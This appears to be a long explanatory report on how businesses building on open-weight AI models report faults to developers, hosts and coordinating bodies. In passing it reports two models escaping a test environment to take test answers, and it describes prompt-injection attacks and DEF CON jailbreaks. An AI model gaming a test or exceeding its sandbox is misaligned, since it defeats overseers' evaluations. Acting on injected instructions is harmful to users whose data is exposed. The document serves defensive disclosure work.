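A company can have a reporting channel despite a low score from Stanford CRFM. The center's *Meta Transparency Report* records no disclosed way to submit feedback on Llama 4, although Meta's use policy for that model includes a feedback form. Meta submitted the answers itself, so even a company's own staff may overlook one of its channels, and an outside firm would have more trouble finding it.

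The scores also don't apply to some well-known open models. Stanford CRFM assessed the closed models Gemini 2.5 from Google, o3 from OpenAI and Mistral Medium 3, but not Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss or Mistral's open models. It did not assess Ai2, the non-profit research institute that develops the OLMo models. These omissions are not evidence that the developers lack a channel for reporting faults in their open weights.

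Before an integrator relies on a contact from one of these companies, it should check which faults the contact handles. For example, Google (2023) published criteria for security reports about its own AI products before it released Gemma. Google accepted reports of attacks that extract sensitive training data or covertly change a model's behaviour. It excluded jailbreaks, false answers and other bad content that a person produces in their own session, and directed those reports to a separate channel for its products. A firm with a faulty copy of Gemma would need to confirm that one of the channels accepts faults in downloaded weights. Even then, the infant doses would probably count as a content problem.

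Ai2 tried a different approach at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in an exercise with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI). DSRI's *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* argues that nobody can report a flaw against a model card that describes the model's properties but not its purpose. For the exercise, Ai2 and DSRI added intended uses to the card so that participants could test the model against them. The exercise was not a standing reporting channel, but a list of intended uses would help the pharmacy firm, which has to show that the model, and not just the assistant, behaved wrongly.

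### Reports through Hugging Face and other hosts

When a developer or adapter has no reporting channel of its own, the model's page on a hosting platform may be the only place to report a problem. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by staff at the open-source software company Red Hat, criticised this arrangement. It found that the only reporting methods model makers shared were two features of Hugging Face. One is the discussion section on a model's page, where anyone can write to the uploader in public. The other is a function for reporting the model to the platform, which at that time also opened a public discussion automatically. The paper complained that Hugging Face had not documented this function well enough for outsiders to examine how it worked or why people had used it.

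A discussion suits the clinic firm better than a report to the platform, because the firm wants the uploader to reproduce and repair a fault. A report makes more sense when the file contains malicious code or the uploader seems to be acting in bad faith. The platform can hide the model, but it did not train the model and may be unable to judge whether a failure rate of 0.8 per cent is a fault.

Public discussion lets other users confirm a fault, as the stranger on GitHub did for Patodiya, and lets integrators unknown to the developer learn of it. For the clinic's failures, these advantages probably outweigh the risk, since an attacker gains little from knowing that a model sometimes fails to recommend an ambulance. But publishing a working method for extracting patients' records would expose every product built on the weights, perhaps for months, because the developer cannot patch the copies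 on other people's servers.

If a firm finds an exploitable fault, it should first try any private address, because even a brief public post tells readers where to look. If that fails, the firm should post only the model's name and revision, say that it has found a security problem, and ask for a private contact. If nobody answers, it can take the matter to the platform or an outside coordinator without having published how to exploit the fault.

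Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed that every model provider offer a confidential way to report security faults, and that reporters contact the provider first. Meta comes closest with its bug bounty. DeepSeek has a security address but no published process for handling reports, and Stanford CRFM found neither an address nor a process at Alibaba. In August 2026, Meta still gave a Hugging Face page as the contact for ordinary faults in Muse Glimmer. The criticism of developers therefore still largely applies. The account of Hugging Face's own procedure is two years old, so integrators should check the platform's current rules before using the report function, especially whether the text will become public.

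A host that runs models can build reporting into the service. Replicate, which runs other developers' models for its customers, attaches a form to each output. *Report output* covers answers that are wrong, inappropriate or broken, or that may infringe copyright. An example of the form names a Llama 2 model and includes the output, so the customer does not have to identify either. Replicate says it will investigate and may pass the output to the model's author if it thinks the author should know.

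The customer therefore has no assurance that Meta will hear about a fault in Llama. Replicate decides whether to pass the report on, and a single bad answer gives it little evidence of a fault. An integrator that has already compared the hosted model with a downloaded copy should write to the host and the developer separately. If only the hosted version fails, the host needs to check its own settings. If both fail, the developer needs to know, and the host's other customers may need a warning.

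### Who should receive a report about a derivative of a derivative

The clinic's model has three makers: the upstream developer, the adapter and the volunteer. The firm might send its report to the volunteer, from whom it got the file, and expect each party to pass it up. This is the least work for the firm, but any of them can break the chain. If each intermediary forwards a report with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that it passes through k of them is

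q × q × … × q = qᵏ.

A long chain of intermediaries loses many reports even when most of them are conscientious. If two intermediaries each forward 80 per cent of the reports they receive, the developer receives 64 per cent. The family tree of IBM's Granite model had five generations, so a report about a model in the last generation would have to pass through five makers to reach IBM. At the same forwarding rate, only 33 per cent of such reports would arrive. The 80 per cent figure is invented and may well be too high for unpaid volunteers. The calculation also assumes that makers act independently, which would not be true of those who work together.

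The firm does better to write directly to everyone involved in fixing the fault, whom it can identify from its tests on each version of the model. It should look for the earliest version with the fault, since whoever made that version is usually best placed to correct it.

| Earliest version with the fault | Who can repair it at the source | Who else should hear |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | Upstream developer | The adapter and the volunteer, whose models may have inherited it |
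| The fine-tuned weights | Adapter | The volunteer, who distributes a compressed copy |
| The compressed file | Volunteer | The adapter, whose users may be downloading that file |
| The firm's own prompt, filters or tools | The firm | Usually nobody, unless the model's documentation misled the firm |

One set of tests can require two reports. In the clinic's first result, some failures came from the original model and others from the adaptation, so the firm should send the evidence about the original weights to the upstream developer and the rest to whoever introduced the additional failures. If it sent both parties the same complaint, each could reasonably blame the other.

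Merged models make the source of a fault harder to find because they have more than one parent. An adapter may combine a medical model with one that is good at conversation, and the fault may come from either parent or appear only in the combination. The firm then has to test both parents. If neither has the fault, the report should go to the adapter who merged them.

Writing to everyone at once is risky when an attacker could exploit the fault, because any recipient might leak it. In that case, the firm should first tell whoever can repair the fault, then tell the others when a fix or workaround is ready. Each message should also list who else has received the report, so that recipients can coordinate and do not each assume that another is handling it.

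### Tracing the chain

To identify these parties, the firm can start with its record of the model's ancestry, but it also needs a working contact for each entry. Incomplete model cards often leave gaps in that record. Chae and colleagues found that developers of even popular models rarely disclose in any standard form whether they used another model's output in training.

Licences can supply some of the missing information. According to Meta's FAQ, a company that builds a product on Llama 4 must prominently display "Built with Llama", and anyone who distributes copies of the model must include a notice file that identifies the licence. Since Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a model trained or improved with Llama must also give it a name beginning with "Llama". These rules help integrators find the original developer and could help Meta find some of the companies it needs to warn. Muse Glimmer's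 Apache licence has no such naming rule, so the model's derivatives may be harder to recognise.

However, the firm should treat a model's name only as a reason to compare the files. Meta's naming rule also applies to a model trained on text written by Llama, even if it contains none of Llama's weights. A fault in such a model could have come through the training text, but Meta could not confirm this just by testing whether the two models' weights share an origin. The name also does not identify the adapters between Llama and the model.

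Copied documentation can send a report to the wrong company. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model derived from Llama, repeats much of Meta's text with the new model's name inserted. It directs reports to Meta's address for misuse of Llama. Someone who followed these instructions to report a fault in Bode would reach Meta, which did not make the adaptation, through a channel meant for reports of misuse.

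It can be just as hard to tell who made a model. The page for *Optime 30B*, uploaded by arpecious, has Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, including the line crediting Meta as the author. An integrator could easily mistake the upload for an official release. It would have to compare the files with Meta's to learn whether the uploader had changed anything, and should do this before reporting a fault to Meta.

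### When an adapter is anonymous or does not answer

Some adapters publish under a username and give no other contact, and others lose interest in a model that people still download. The firm can post in the model's discussion section, but it should decide how long to wait for a reply. A few days might be enough if patients are at risk and the firm has evidence that other products use the model, while a minor fault can wait for weeks. This deadline is only for the firm's own planning, because the adapter has no obligation to respond by a particular time unless the two have agreed on one.

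When the date passes, the next step depends on where the fault began. If the fault is in the original weights, the upstream developer can reproduce and repair it without the adapter's help, and the firm should already have contacted that developer. Adapters who are still active can then rebuild their models from the corrected version. The silent adapter's model will keep the fault unless someone else rebuilds it.

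If the fault began with the silent adapter, the upstream developer can do much less. It can confirm that its own model passes the test and perhaps warn people about the derivative, but it does not control the adapter's account. The hosting platform has some control, so the firm can ask it to add a warning or remove the file. The firm can also return to the last version without the fault and repeat the later steps itself. For the clinic, this might mean compressing the adapter's medical model again with calibration. If the licence allows redistribution, the firm could publish the working file and link to it from the discussion about the old one.

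A firm that publishes a corrected version of a model becomes an adapter, and other people may start sending it reports. A small company might prefer to warn the platform and use the corrected file privately. That protects its own patients, but other clinics may keep using the faulty version, and the firm has no list of them.

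## Intermediaries that pass reports between companies

Writing directly to whoever can repair a fault is usually simplest, but it does not always work. The developer may have no working address or may never answer. The flaw may also affect models from several developers. Suppose the pharmacy firm looks for a replacement model and finds that hidden text in a prescription also fools models from three other companies. Every affected developer needs to know, since none can repair another's model.

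An outside body may have a contact at the developer that the integrator lacks, and the developer may find that body harder to ignore than a small, unfamiliar firm. When several developers share a flaw, the outside body can get them to agree on a date for publishing it, so that the first repair does not reveal the attack while the other models are still exposed. It can also pass warnings from a developer to integrators the developer cannot identify. Few organisations do all of this, and some only deliver reports or only publish them, so an integrator needs to know which service it is getting.

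### FLARE-AI and the single report

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form from Longpre and colleagues, is meant to deliver one report to many recipients. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to AI companies (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and each accepted reports only about its owner's systems. The other eight accepted reports about anyone's systems. The survey did not include a form from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, so it is more informative about intermediaries than about the developers of most open models.

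Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. These processes may see little use, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and the longest, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Most forms collected only the model's name or left other details to free text, so an integrator that had recorded a revision and a file hash would often find no standard field for them.

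Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on early versions of the form. Recipients wanted the form to collect more information, while reporters wanted fewer questions. Security researchers also tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. In response to the feedback, the team changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because the original seemed to imply that the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. This should help integrators that worry about liability. The participants came from model developers, coordinators, databases, universities, bug-bounty platforms, and safety and policy organisations. The groups consulted did not include companies that build products on other people's models, which have different evidence and concerns from security researchers.

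The finished form begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If it does, the form blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine the type of report and which questions follow. The table applies the three questions to the pharmacy and clinic cases.

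| Has it caused harm? | Could someone with bad intent use it? | Type of report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Security incident | Hidden text has exposed a customer's records |
| Yes | No | Real-world incident | A child has fallen ill after a parent followed the assistant's dose |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability | The firm finds the hidden-text attack in its own tests |
| No | No | Hazard | The chatbot offers a man with chest pain an appointment, and a nurse steps in |

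FLARE-AI would record the clinic example as a hazard, but Wei and Heim would classify it as an incident. Their proposals, which concern reports to institutions that oversee AI products, count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not. The clinic firm should therefore describe what happened in plain words rather than rely on the label, or two recipients may think they are dealing with separate events.

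Six fields are required: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The full version has up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the fault, statistical results and evidence files. The clinic firm could enter its 16 failures in 2,000 runs there, along with the test messages.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can read. The file can be in JSON, a common format that pairs each piece of information with a label, or JSON-LD, which also links the labels to shared definitions. With JSON-LD, a recipient's software can identify which entry is an AI system and which is its version, even if the recipient's database uses different names for them. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into a specific recipient's format. This could save a developer from retyping reports and help it find multiple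 reports about the same model.

The reporter can download the file and send it themselves, or choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases and have FLARE-AI send the report through their software interfaces or official email addresses. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. For example, if a report names a model, it would suggest that model's developer. By default, the service does not store reports.

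FLARE-AI saves the most work when several companies need the same report. Suppose the pharmacy firm's attack works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the firm also wants help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities. Based on the forms in the survey, the firm would have to complete 5 required fields for Anthropic, 8 or 9 for Google, 4 for OpenAI and 13 for CERT/CC, a total of 30 or 31. FLARE-AI requires 6. The recipients may have further questions, and Longpre and colleagues accept that no single form can collect everything they need.

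A more serious limitation for the clinic firm is that FLARE-AI does not yet cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's API. Longpre and colleagues leave these flaws to future work. If the firm names only the compressed file it downloaded, the software may have no way to identify the original developer as someone to notify. The firm therefore needs to trace the file back to the original weights, name them in the report and select their developer as a recipient.

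There is also no evidence yet that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The trials with security researchers exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed, but did not compare FLARE-AI with existing systems on how many people report or how recipients respond. Easier reporting could even slow recipients down if, as researchers in the consultation warned, reports that differ only slightly in their prompts flood the system.

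FLARE-AI carries out only part of the plan in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which called for a standard report, legal protection for good-faith researchers, rewards for finding flaws, and a central organisation to triage reports and coordinate the parties. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and a means of delivery, but recipients still decide whether a report is valid and who should act on it. If a developer ignores an integrator's email, sending the same message through FLARE-AI may not change much unless the integrator also sends it to an organisation that will follow it up.

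### CERT/CC and the public databases

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best established intermediary. It helps reporters and software makers coordinate the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, and has begun to handle AI systems too. Its guide to coordination among several parties is widely used in the security field. It accepts anonymous reports and asks whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to. Among the 12 systems, only Google's form also included this question. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide how urgently to act.

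The pharmacy firm would have good reason to report the hidden-text attack to CERT/CC, particularly if it affects several developers' models. The clinic firm would not, because its chatbot failed without an attacker and CERT/CC's form accepts only vulnerabilities. The security consultant Jacob Krell notes a similar gap with AI agents in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). He points out that when a model uses access it should not have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He mainly means CVE numbers, which security teams use to refer to known software flaws.

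Public databases accept a wider range of problems. The AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly collects incidents reported in the news and groups them so that people can study trends, but its form also accepts hazards and vulnerabilities. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts submitted vulnerabilities and hazards into security, ethics and performance. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, both databases publish what they accept, but neither has a process to pass reports to the affected companies.

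Mozilla runs another service, 0DIN, which combines a bug bounty for AI systems with coordination between reporters and vendors. It accepts hazards as well as vulnerabilities, so in principle it could help the clinic firm. But its form classifies problems by the attacker's tactics, so it may not suit a fault that involves no attacker. The firm should ask whether 0DIN handles such faults before relying on it.

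| Organisation | What it accepts | What it does with a report | Can it bring integrator and developer together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Coordinates with the affected companies and can publish the flaw | Yes, if an attacker could exploit the flaw |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | Coordinates with the affected companies and can publish the flaw | Yes, but it is geared to attacks |
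| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Publishes it in a catalogue | No |
| AIID | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Publishes it and links it to similar cases | No |

The clinic firm could still submit an entry about the original weights to the AVID database. This would let other integrators learn of the fault, including those the firm could never have identified. It might also prompt an unresponsive developer to reply, since the developer's customers can read the entry too. The firm should send the developer a link, because the database may not notify it. The order of reporting matters more for the hidden-text attack, so the pharmacy firm should report to CERT/CC first and wait to submit database entries until the developers have had a chance to act.

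None of these organisations can force a developer to fix anything. CERT/CC can find the right person and agree on a timetable, but if the developer has abandoned the model, CERT/CC can only warn the model's users, who can then add a filter or switch to another model.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A proposed organisation, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would take on more of this work. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, introduced a draft of SAFE on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Red Hat, wrote the draft. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, alert affected organisations, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish advice based on what it learns. It would cover both open and proprietary systems, and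 no single company would control its findings.

The alliance had formed a week earlier. Riley (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, recounts that OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers. By the time of the proposal, the alliance had more than 120 members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Members that matter to people who build on open models include Mistral and Microsoft, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation*, and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

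The foundation promises "timely notification" in its announcement but gives no deadlines. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports deadlines from the draft. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

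If the pharmacy firm were a member and discovered on a Thursday that its assistant had disclosed customers' records, it would have to tell the affected customers by Sunday and report to SAFE by the following Wednesday. The preliminary account would be due about a month after the discovery. By the 90-day update, the firm might have added a filter to its own product but still be waiting for the developer to repair the model.

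It is less certain that SAFE would alert that developer. The foundation wants SAFE's reviews to cover models and supply-chain dependencies as well as the tools and people around them, so its analysts could well trace an incident to the original weights. But the announcement does not define "affected organisation". The term clearly fits a company whose data an agent has stolen. If SAFE is to help integrators, its drafters should settle whether the term also fits the company that trained the agent's model, or the thousands of others that use the same weights.

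The clinic's failures may fall outside SAFE. Axios lists the main events that members would have to report: an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. Members would also report some near misses. These are all security matters, whereas a chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Tuesday has given dangerous medical advice. The firm might persuade SAFE to accept the case, but the draft does not seem intended to cover such cases.

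Members would also have to preserve evidence, including prompts, the agent's actions, its use of tools and its permissions. This is most of what an integrator needs to trace a fault, and an agreed standard for keeping it could help even companies that never report an incident. Krell expects the greatest benefit to come from reports of near misses, which companies otherwise rarely publish.

SAFE's supporters compare it to NASA's aviation reporting scheme in the US, but SAFE lacks that scheme's formal protection for those who report. Its backers are counting on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, NVIDIA helped write the proposal, and a company that supported it in August may still decide, on its lawyers' advice, not to report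 an incident of its own.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as the current request for comments and invited responses on GitHub. There seems to have been no announcement since then of a final version or a starting date, so an integrator cannot rely on SAFE to report a fault today.

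### Sharing among members and access for small firms

Large developers already tell each other about faults. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks of advanced AI. The first six participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats from people trying to gain access to or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

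The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the arrangement narrow. Companies will stop sharing if they fear a lawsuit, a penalty or helping a competitor, so the Forum built legal and technical safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. A narrow scope also brings together the teams that work on a particular risk and spares them reports they cannot use. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It does not describe them, and its account of its own programme is not strong evidence of their size.

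A small integrator gets little from this directly. If the pharmacy firm reported its attack to Meta, Meta might pass the report to the other five companies, which could save the firm several messages. But the firm would not be part of the exchange and might never learn what the others found. The pilot also left out Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, so Meta's competitors in the United States could learn of a flaw shared by Llama and Qwen without Alibaba hearing of it. The Forum plans to add other frontier developers and distribute safety tools more widely, which may help smaller firms later, but it has not announced a way for those firms to send in reports.

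Government-backed arrangements in the United States have not filled the gap. The cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published a playbook for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The White House later ordered a dedicated centre for sharing AI security information. In February 2026, a CISA official told reporters that talks with industry were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

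Open systems, by contrast, accept reports from anyone. A firm with five employees can fill in FLARE-AI's form or submit a case to AVID as easily as a large one. But the recipients have to deal with inaccurate and duplicate reports, and they may hesitate to send confidential details back to someone they do not know. SAFE would fall in between. Its draft invites independent researchers and companies that deploy models to take part, and the alliance's website invites industry, researchers and governments to join. The website does not mention a membership fee, and the foundation's announcement does not specify whether a firm could report or receive an alert without joining.

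If SAFE or a similar clearing house came to depend on membership fees, small integrators would have reason to worry, because paying members would expect to hear about faults first and to have their own problems dealt with first. If members learned of an attack on an open model immediately and everyone else learned of it 90 days later, members could protect their products in the meantime while other firms kept using the same weights without knowing the risk. The risk to those firms might even grow when a member released a repaired model, because attackers could compare the old and new versions to work out what had changed. Firms that cannot afford the fee are also likely to be the least able to find the fault themselves.

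Supporters of paid clearing houses can reasonably reply that checking reports and contacting developers takes skilled staff, and that volunteers may not be able to do it reliably for years. Outsiders also benefit from that work if the clearing house publishes its findings. Confidentiality at the start protects non-members too, because an early public warning might give attackers a working method before anyone has a fix. Companies might also report much less if anyone could join and read their reports.

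That reply justifies a short period of secrecy for an attack like the pharmacy firm's, but not limits on who can report, since a clearing house can accept a non-member's report without revealing anything to the non-member. It is also weak for the clinic's failures, where secrecy gives little protection against attackers and leaves other clinics unaware of a danger to their patients. A clearing house could answer most of the objection by accepting reports from anyone for free, sharing sensitive details first with whoever can fix the problem, and setting a date for a public warning that members cannot postpone merely for convenience. SAFE's 30-day account comes close to such a date, but the words "when appropriate" leave room for delay. The charge that members come first is plausible, but there seems to be no published comparison of how quickly members and non-members of any AI clearing house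 receive warnings.

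## How a developer decides whether to accept a report

A developer that receives a report must decide whether it describes a fault in the model. Software companies handle reports of security holes through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a hole tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts this routine for AI models and defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The intent is what the developer built the model to do and how well it should do it. The scope sets the limits and excludes known faults that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

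Under the proposal, the developer checks that the reporter's examples support the complaint, then judges whether the behaviour breaches the model's stated intent and scope. For an open model, it makes sense to ask five questions in order: whether the report is about this model, whether the developer can reproduce the failure, whether the behaviour breaches the intent and scope, how severe it is, and who should act. The early questions take little work to answer and may make the later ones unnecessary.

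### Identity and reproduction

The developer can start by comparing the file hash in the report with the hashes of its own releases. If the clinic firm had tested only the volunteer's compressed file, the developer could fairly reply that it never released that file. The firm also tested the original weights, so this objection does not apply.

The developer then reruns the failing inputs with the reporter's settings. Cattell and colleagues want software to do this automatically. They also want developers to keep the examples from every accepted report and rerun them on later versions, because a fault that disappears from one version can return in another. Open weights make failures easier to reproduce because a downloaded model stays the same, so the reporter, the developer and an outside expert can all run the same test a year later. Customers of a closed service often cannot see which version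 they are using, and they cannot reproduce a failure after the company changes the model.

Automatic checks matter more now that AI writes many of the reports. Inaccurate AI-written bug reports flooded software maintainers in the first four months of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most AI-written reports are now valid, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot. In July the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities, held a forum on the problem. Speakers asked for short reports with proof of the fault, a test and, where possible, a proposed repair. An integrator can usually supply the proof and the test for a model, but a repair may require retraining.

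### How the wording of intent and scope decides a case

A narrow scope lets a developer reject an accurate report. Cattell and colleagues include this sample scope statement: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, like the hidden text in the pharmacy firm's prescriptions. A developer with this scope statement could reject the firm's report without disputing its evidence, and the attack would still work. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect developers to close reports of out-of-scope safety problems as "invalid".

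A developer sometimes has good reason to set a narrow scope. Mistral released a base model for others to fine-tune and build into larger systems, and it would be odd to blame that model for lacking a product's safeguards. But "invalid" is a poor label for a confirmed failure, because other integrators may think the reporter was wrong. A developer could instead record the report as confirmed but out of scope, which would warn integrators to add their own protection.

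A vague model card can't settle a dispute over a report. If the developer promises only a "safe and helpful assistant", the clinic firm can argue that a safe assistant would send a man with chest pain to hospital, and the developer can answer that no model is right every time. Cattell and colleagues therefore ask for measurable claims. They give the example of a malware detector whose maker promises a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 endpoints, such as computers. The developer of the clinic's model might similarly promise at most one failure per 1,000 descriptions of an emergency. The firm's 16 failures in 2,000 would be eight times that rate, far too many to be explained by chance.

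Few developers will make such a promise about every possible use of a general model. For uses they did not foresee, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause. Once a use passes a set threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments, the developer adds it to the model card and accepts reports about it. The clause is harder to apply to open models because their developers cannot count deployments. Download counts for medical derivatives might be a rough substitute, but they would miss private adaptations and include people who never used the file.

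### Why one bad output may prove little

People expect a language model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer may tell the developer nothing new. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter. Even a report of thousands of missed emails may lead the developer to do little more than update the training data, whereas an easy way to get past the filter could require a change to how it works.

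Selection can make a rare failure look common. Suppose a reporter sends 40 prompts, and the model fails on all of them. The developer then draws an unbiased sample of 5,000 prompts from the same kind of use and finds 5 failures. The estimated failure rate is

5 / 5,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent,

with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.23 per cent by Wilson's method. If the reporter had drawn 40 prompts at random from the same use, the probability that all of them would fail is about 0.001⁴⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰. The reporter must have selected them somehow, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. A person who tried 40,000 random prompts and kept only the failures would end up with about 40. The list proves that the model can fail in these ways, but it gives no idea how often.

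The developer may still have good reason to act on the 40 prompts. An attacker also selects prompts, so if these 40 extract patients' records, the failure rate in ordinary use hardly matters. Some failures are so serious that a single one justifies action, as Cattell and colleagues accept. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

The selected prompts may also share a feature that the overall failure rate does not show. Suppose all 40 are in Portuguese, as is one prompt in every 1,000 in ordinary use. A model that failed on every Portuguese prompt and no others would have an overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent. The developer should read the five failures from its own test and try a few hundred new Portuguese prompts. If the model fails on most of them, the reporter has found a serious flaw affecting one group of users. If it fails on almost none,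 the way the prompts were selected probably explains the failures on the list.

A developer's sample can also mislead, since prompts written by its own engineers may be much tidier than messages from frightened patients. Cattell and colleagues worry that companies will reject valid reports on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can verify. When the weights are open, the developer can largely address this concern by sharing its sample, because the reporter can then repeat the test.

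### Severity and responsibility

Severity depends on how much harm one failure can do, how often it happens and how many people are exposed. The developer of an open model rarely knows how many people are exposed. If products built on the clinic's original model received 10,000 emergency messages a month, a failure rate of 0.8 per cent would leave about 80 patients without advice to call an ambulance. The clinic firm can report its own volume, but the developer would have to ask other integrators for theirs or make a cautious guess.

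Judging the harm can also take knowledge that the developer's staff lack. An engineer can count how often a chatbot recommends an ambulance, but it takes a clinician to judge which messages called for that advice. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that some output offends one group but not another, and that attitudes change, so a developer may have to revise its judgment after closing a case.

Finally, the developer may agree that a failure is real and serious but conclude that the adapter or the integrator should act, because the original weights pass the test. The developer should say whom it considers responsible and share its test results. Otherwise the next company the integrator contacts may well repeat the tests and send the integrator back to the developer.

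### The OLMo trial at DEF CON

Coordinated flaw disclosure was untested when Cattell and Ghosh developed it, as AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* acknowledges. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, Ai2 and DSRI ran an early trial of parts of it on a real model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise.

Participants tested OLMo together with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, namely that OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would prevent harmful ones. Participants had to show that the system did not meet these claims, and judges assessed each report on its significance, its evidence and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation.

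The organisers had only three months to prepare, so they combined existing tools. Most participants entered prompts and wrote their reports in an interface from Dreadnode, a security start-up. They then discussed the reports with the judges through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties. The system logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the model's failures and hide its successes. There is no such independent record when an integrator tests the weights on its own machines.

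The judges came from Ai2 and DSRI's parent organisation, the UL Research Institutes, and included people responsible for OLMo's safety. Other volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the only decision-makers McGregor and colleagues describe are these judges, who represented the developer. The trial therefore did little to test whether an outside panel could overrule a developer.

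Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues do not give the number of accepted reports, but they mention rewards of $50 and $500 and one bonus of $1,000. If there were no other bonuses, that total means the organisers paid for between 20 and 110 reports. Some of the smaller rewards went to interesting single prompts that did not demonstrate a systematic flaw.

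The judges ran quick checks on each report before a full review, and they sent most reports back at this first stage. The most common reason was that a participant had shown just one example of a known kind of failure. Participants found this frustrating, so during the first day the judges introduced the $50 reward for single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past the safeguards. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for these.

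The judges first rejected one security engineer's single-prompt jailbreaks, then paid for some of them under the new rule, then stopped paying for them. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments. His case suggests that a developer should acknowledge a weak but honest first report and explain what is missing, although one participant is limited evidence.

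A policy researcher found that the broad claims in OLMo's model card seemed to cover legal advice, which OLMo readily gave and sometimes got wrong. Ai2 had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, but participants had not received it. The judges added the exclusion to the card so that future integrators would know not to rely on OLMo for legal advice, but OLMo's answers did not change. If developers could always resolve a report this way, they would have an incentive to write broad promises and withdraw each one when somebody tested it.

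A developer can exclude uses once they prove unsafe or list only the uses it supports, and McGregor and colleagues favour combining the two. They also advise a developer that cannot judge reports about a specialised use to consider excluding that use and training the model to refuse such requests. Excluding medical uses would defeat the purpose of a medical model, so its developer would need clinicians available to review reports.

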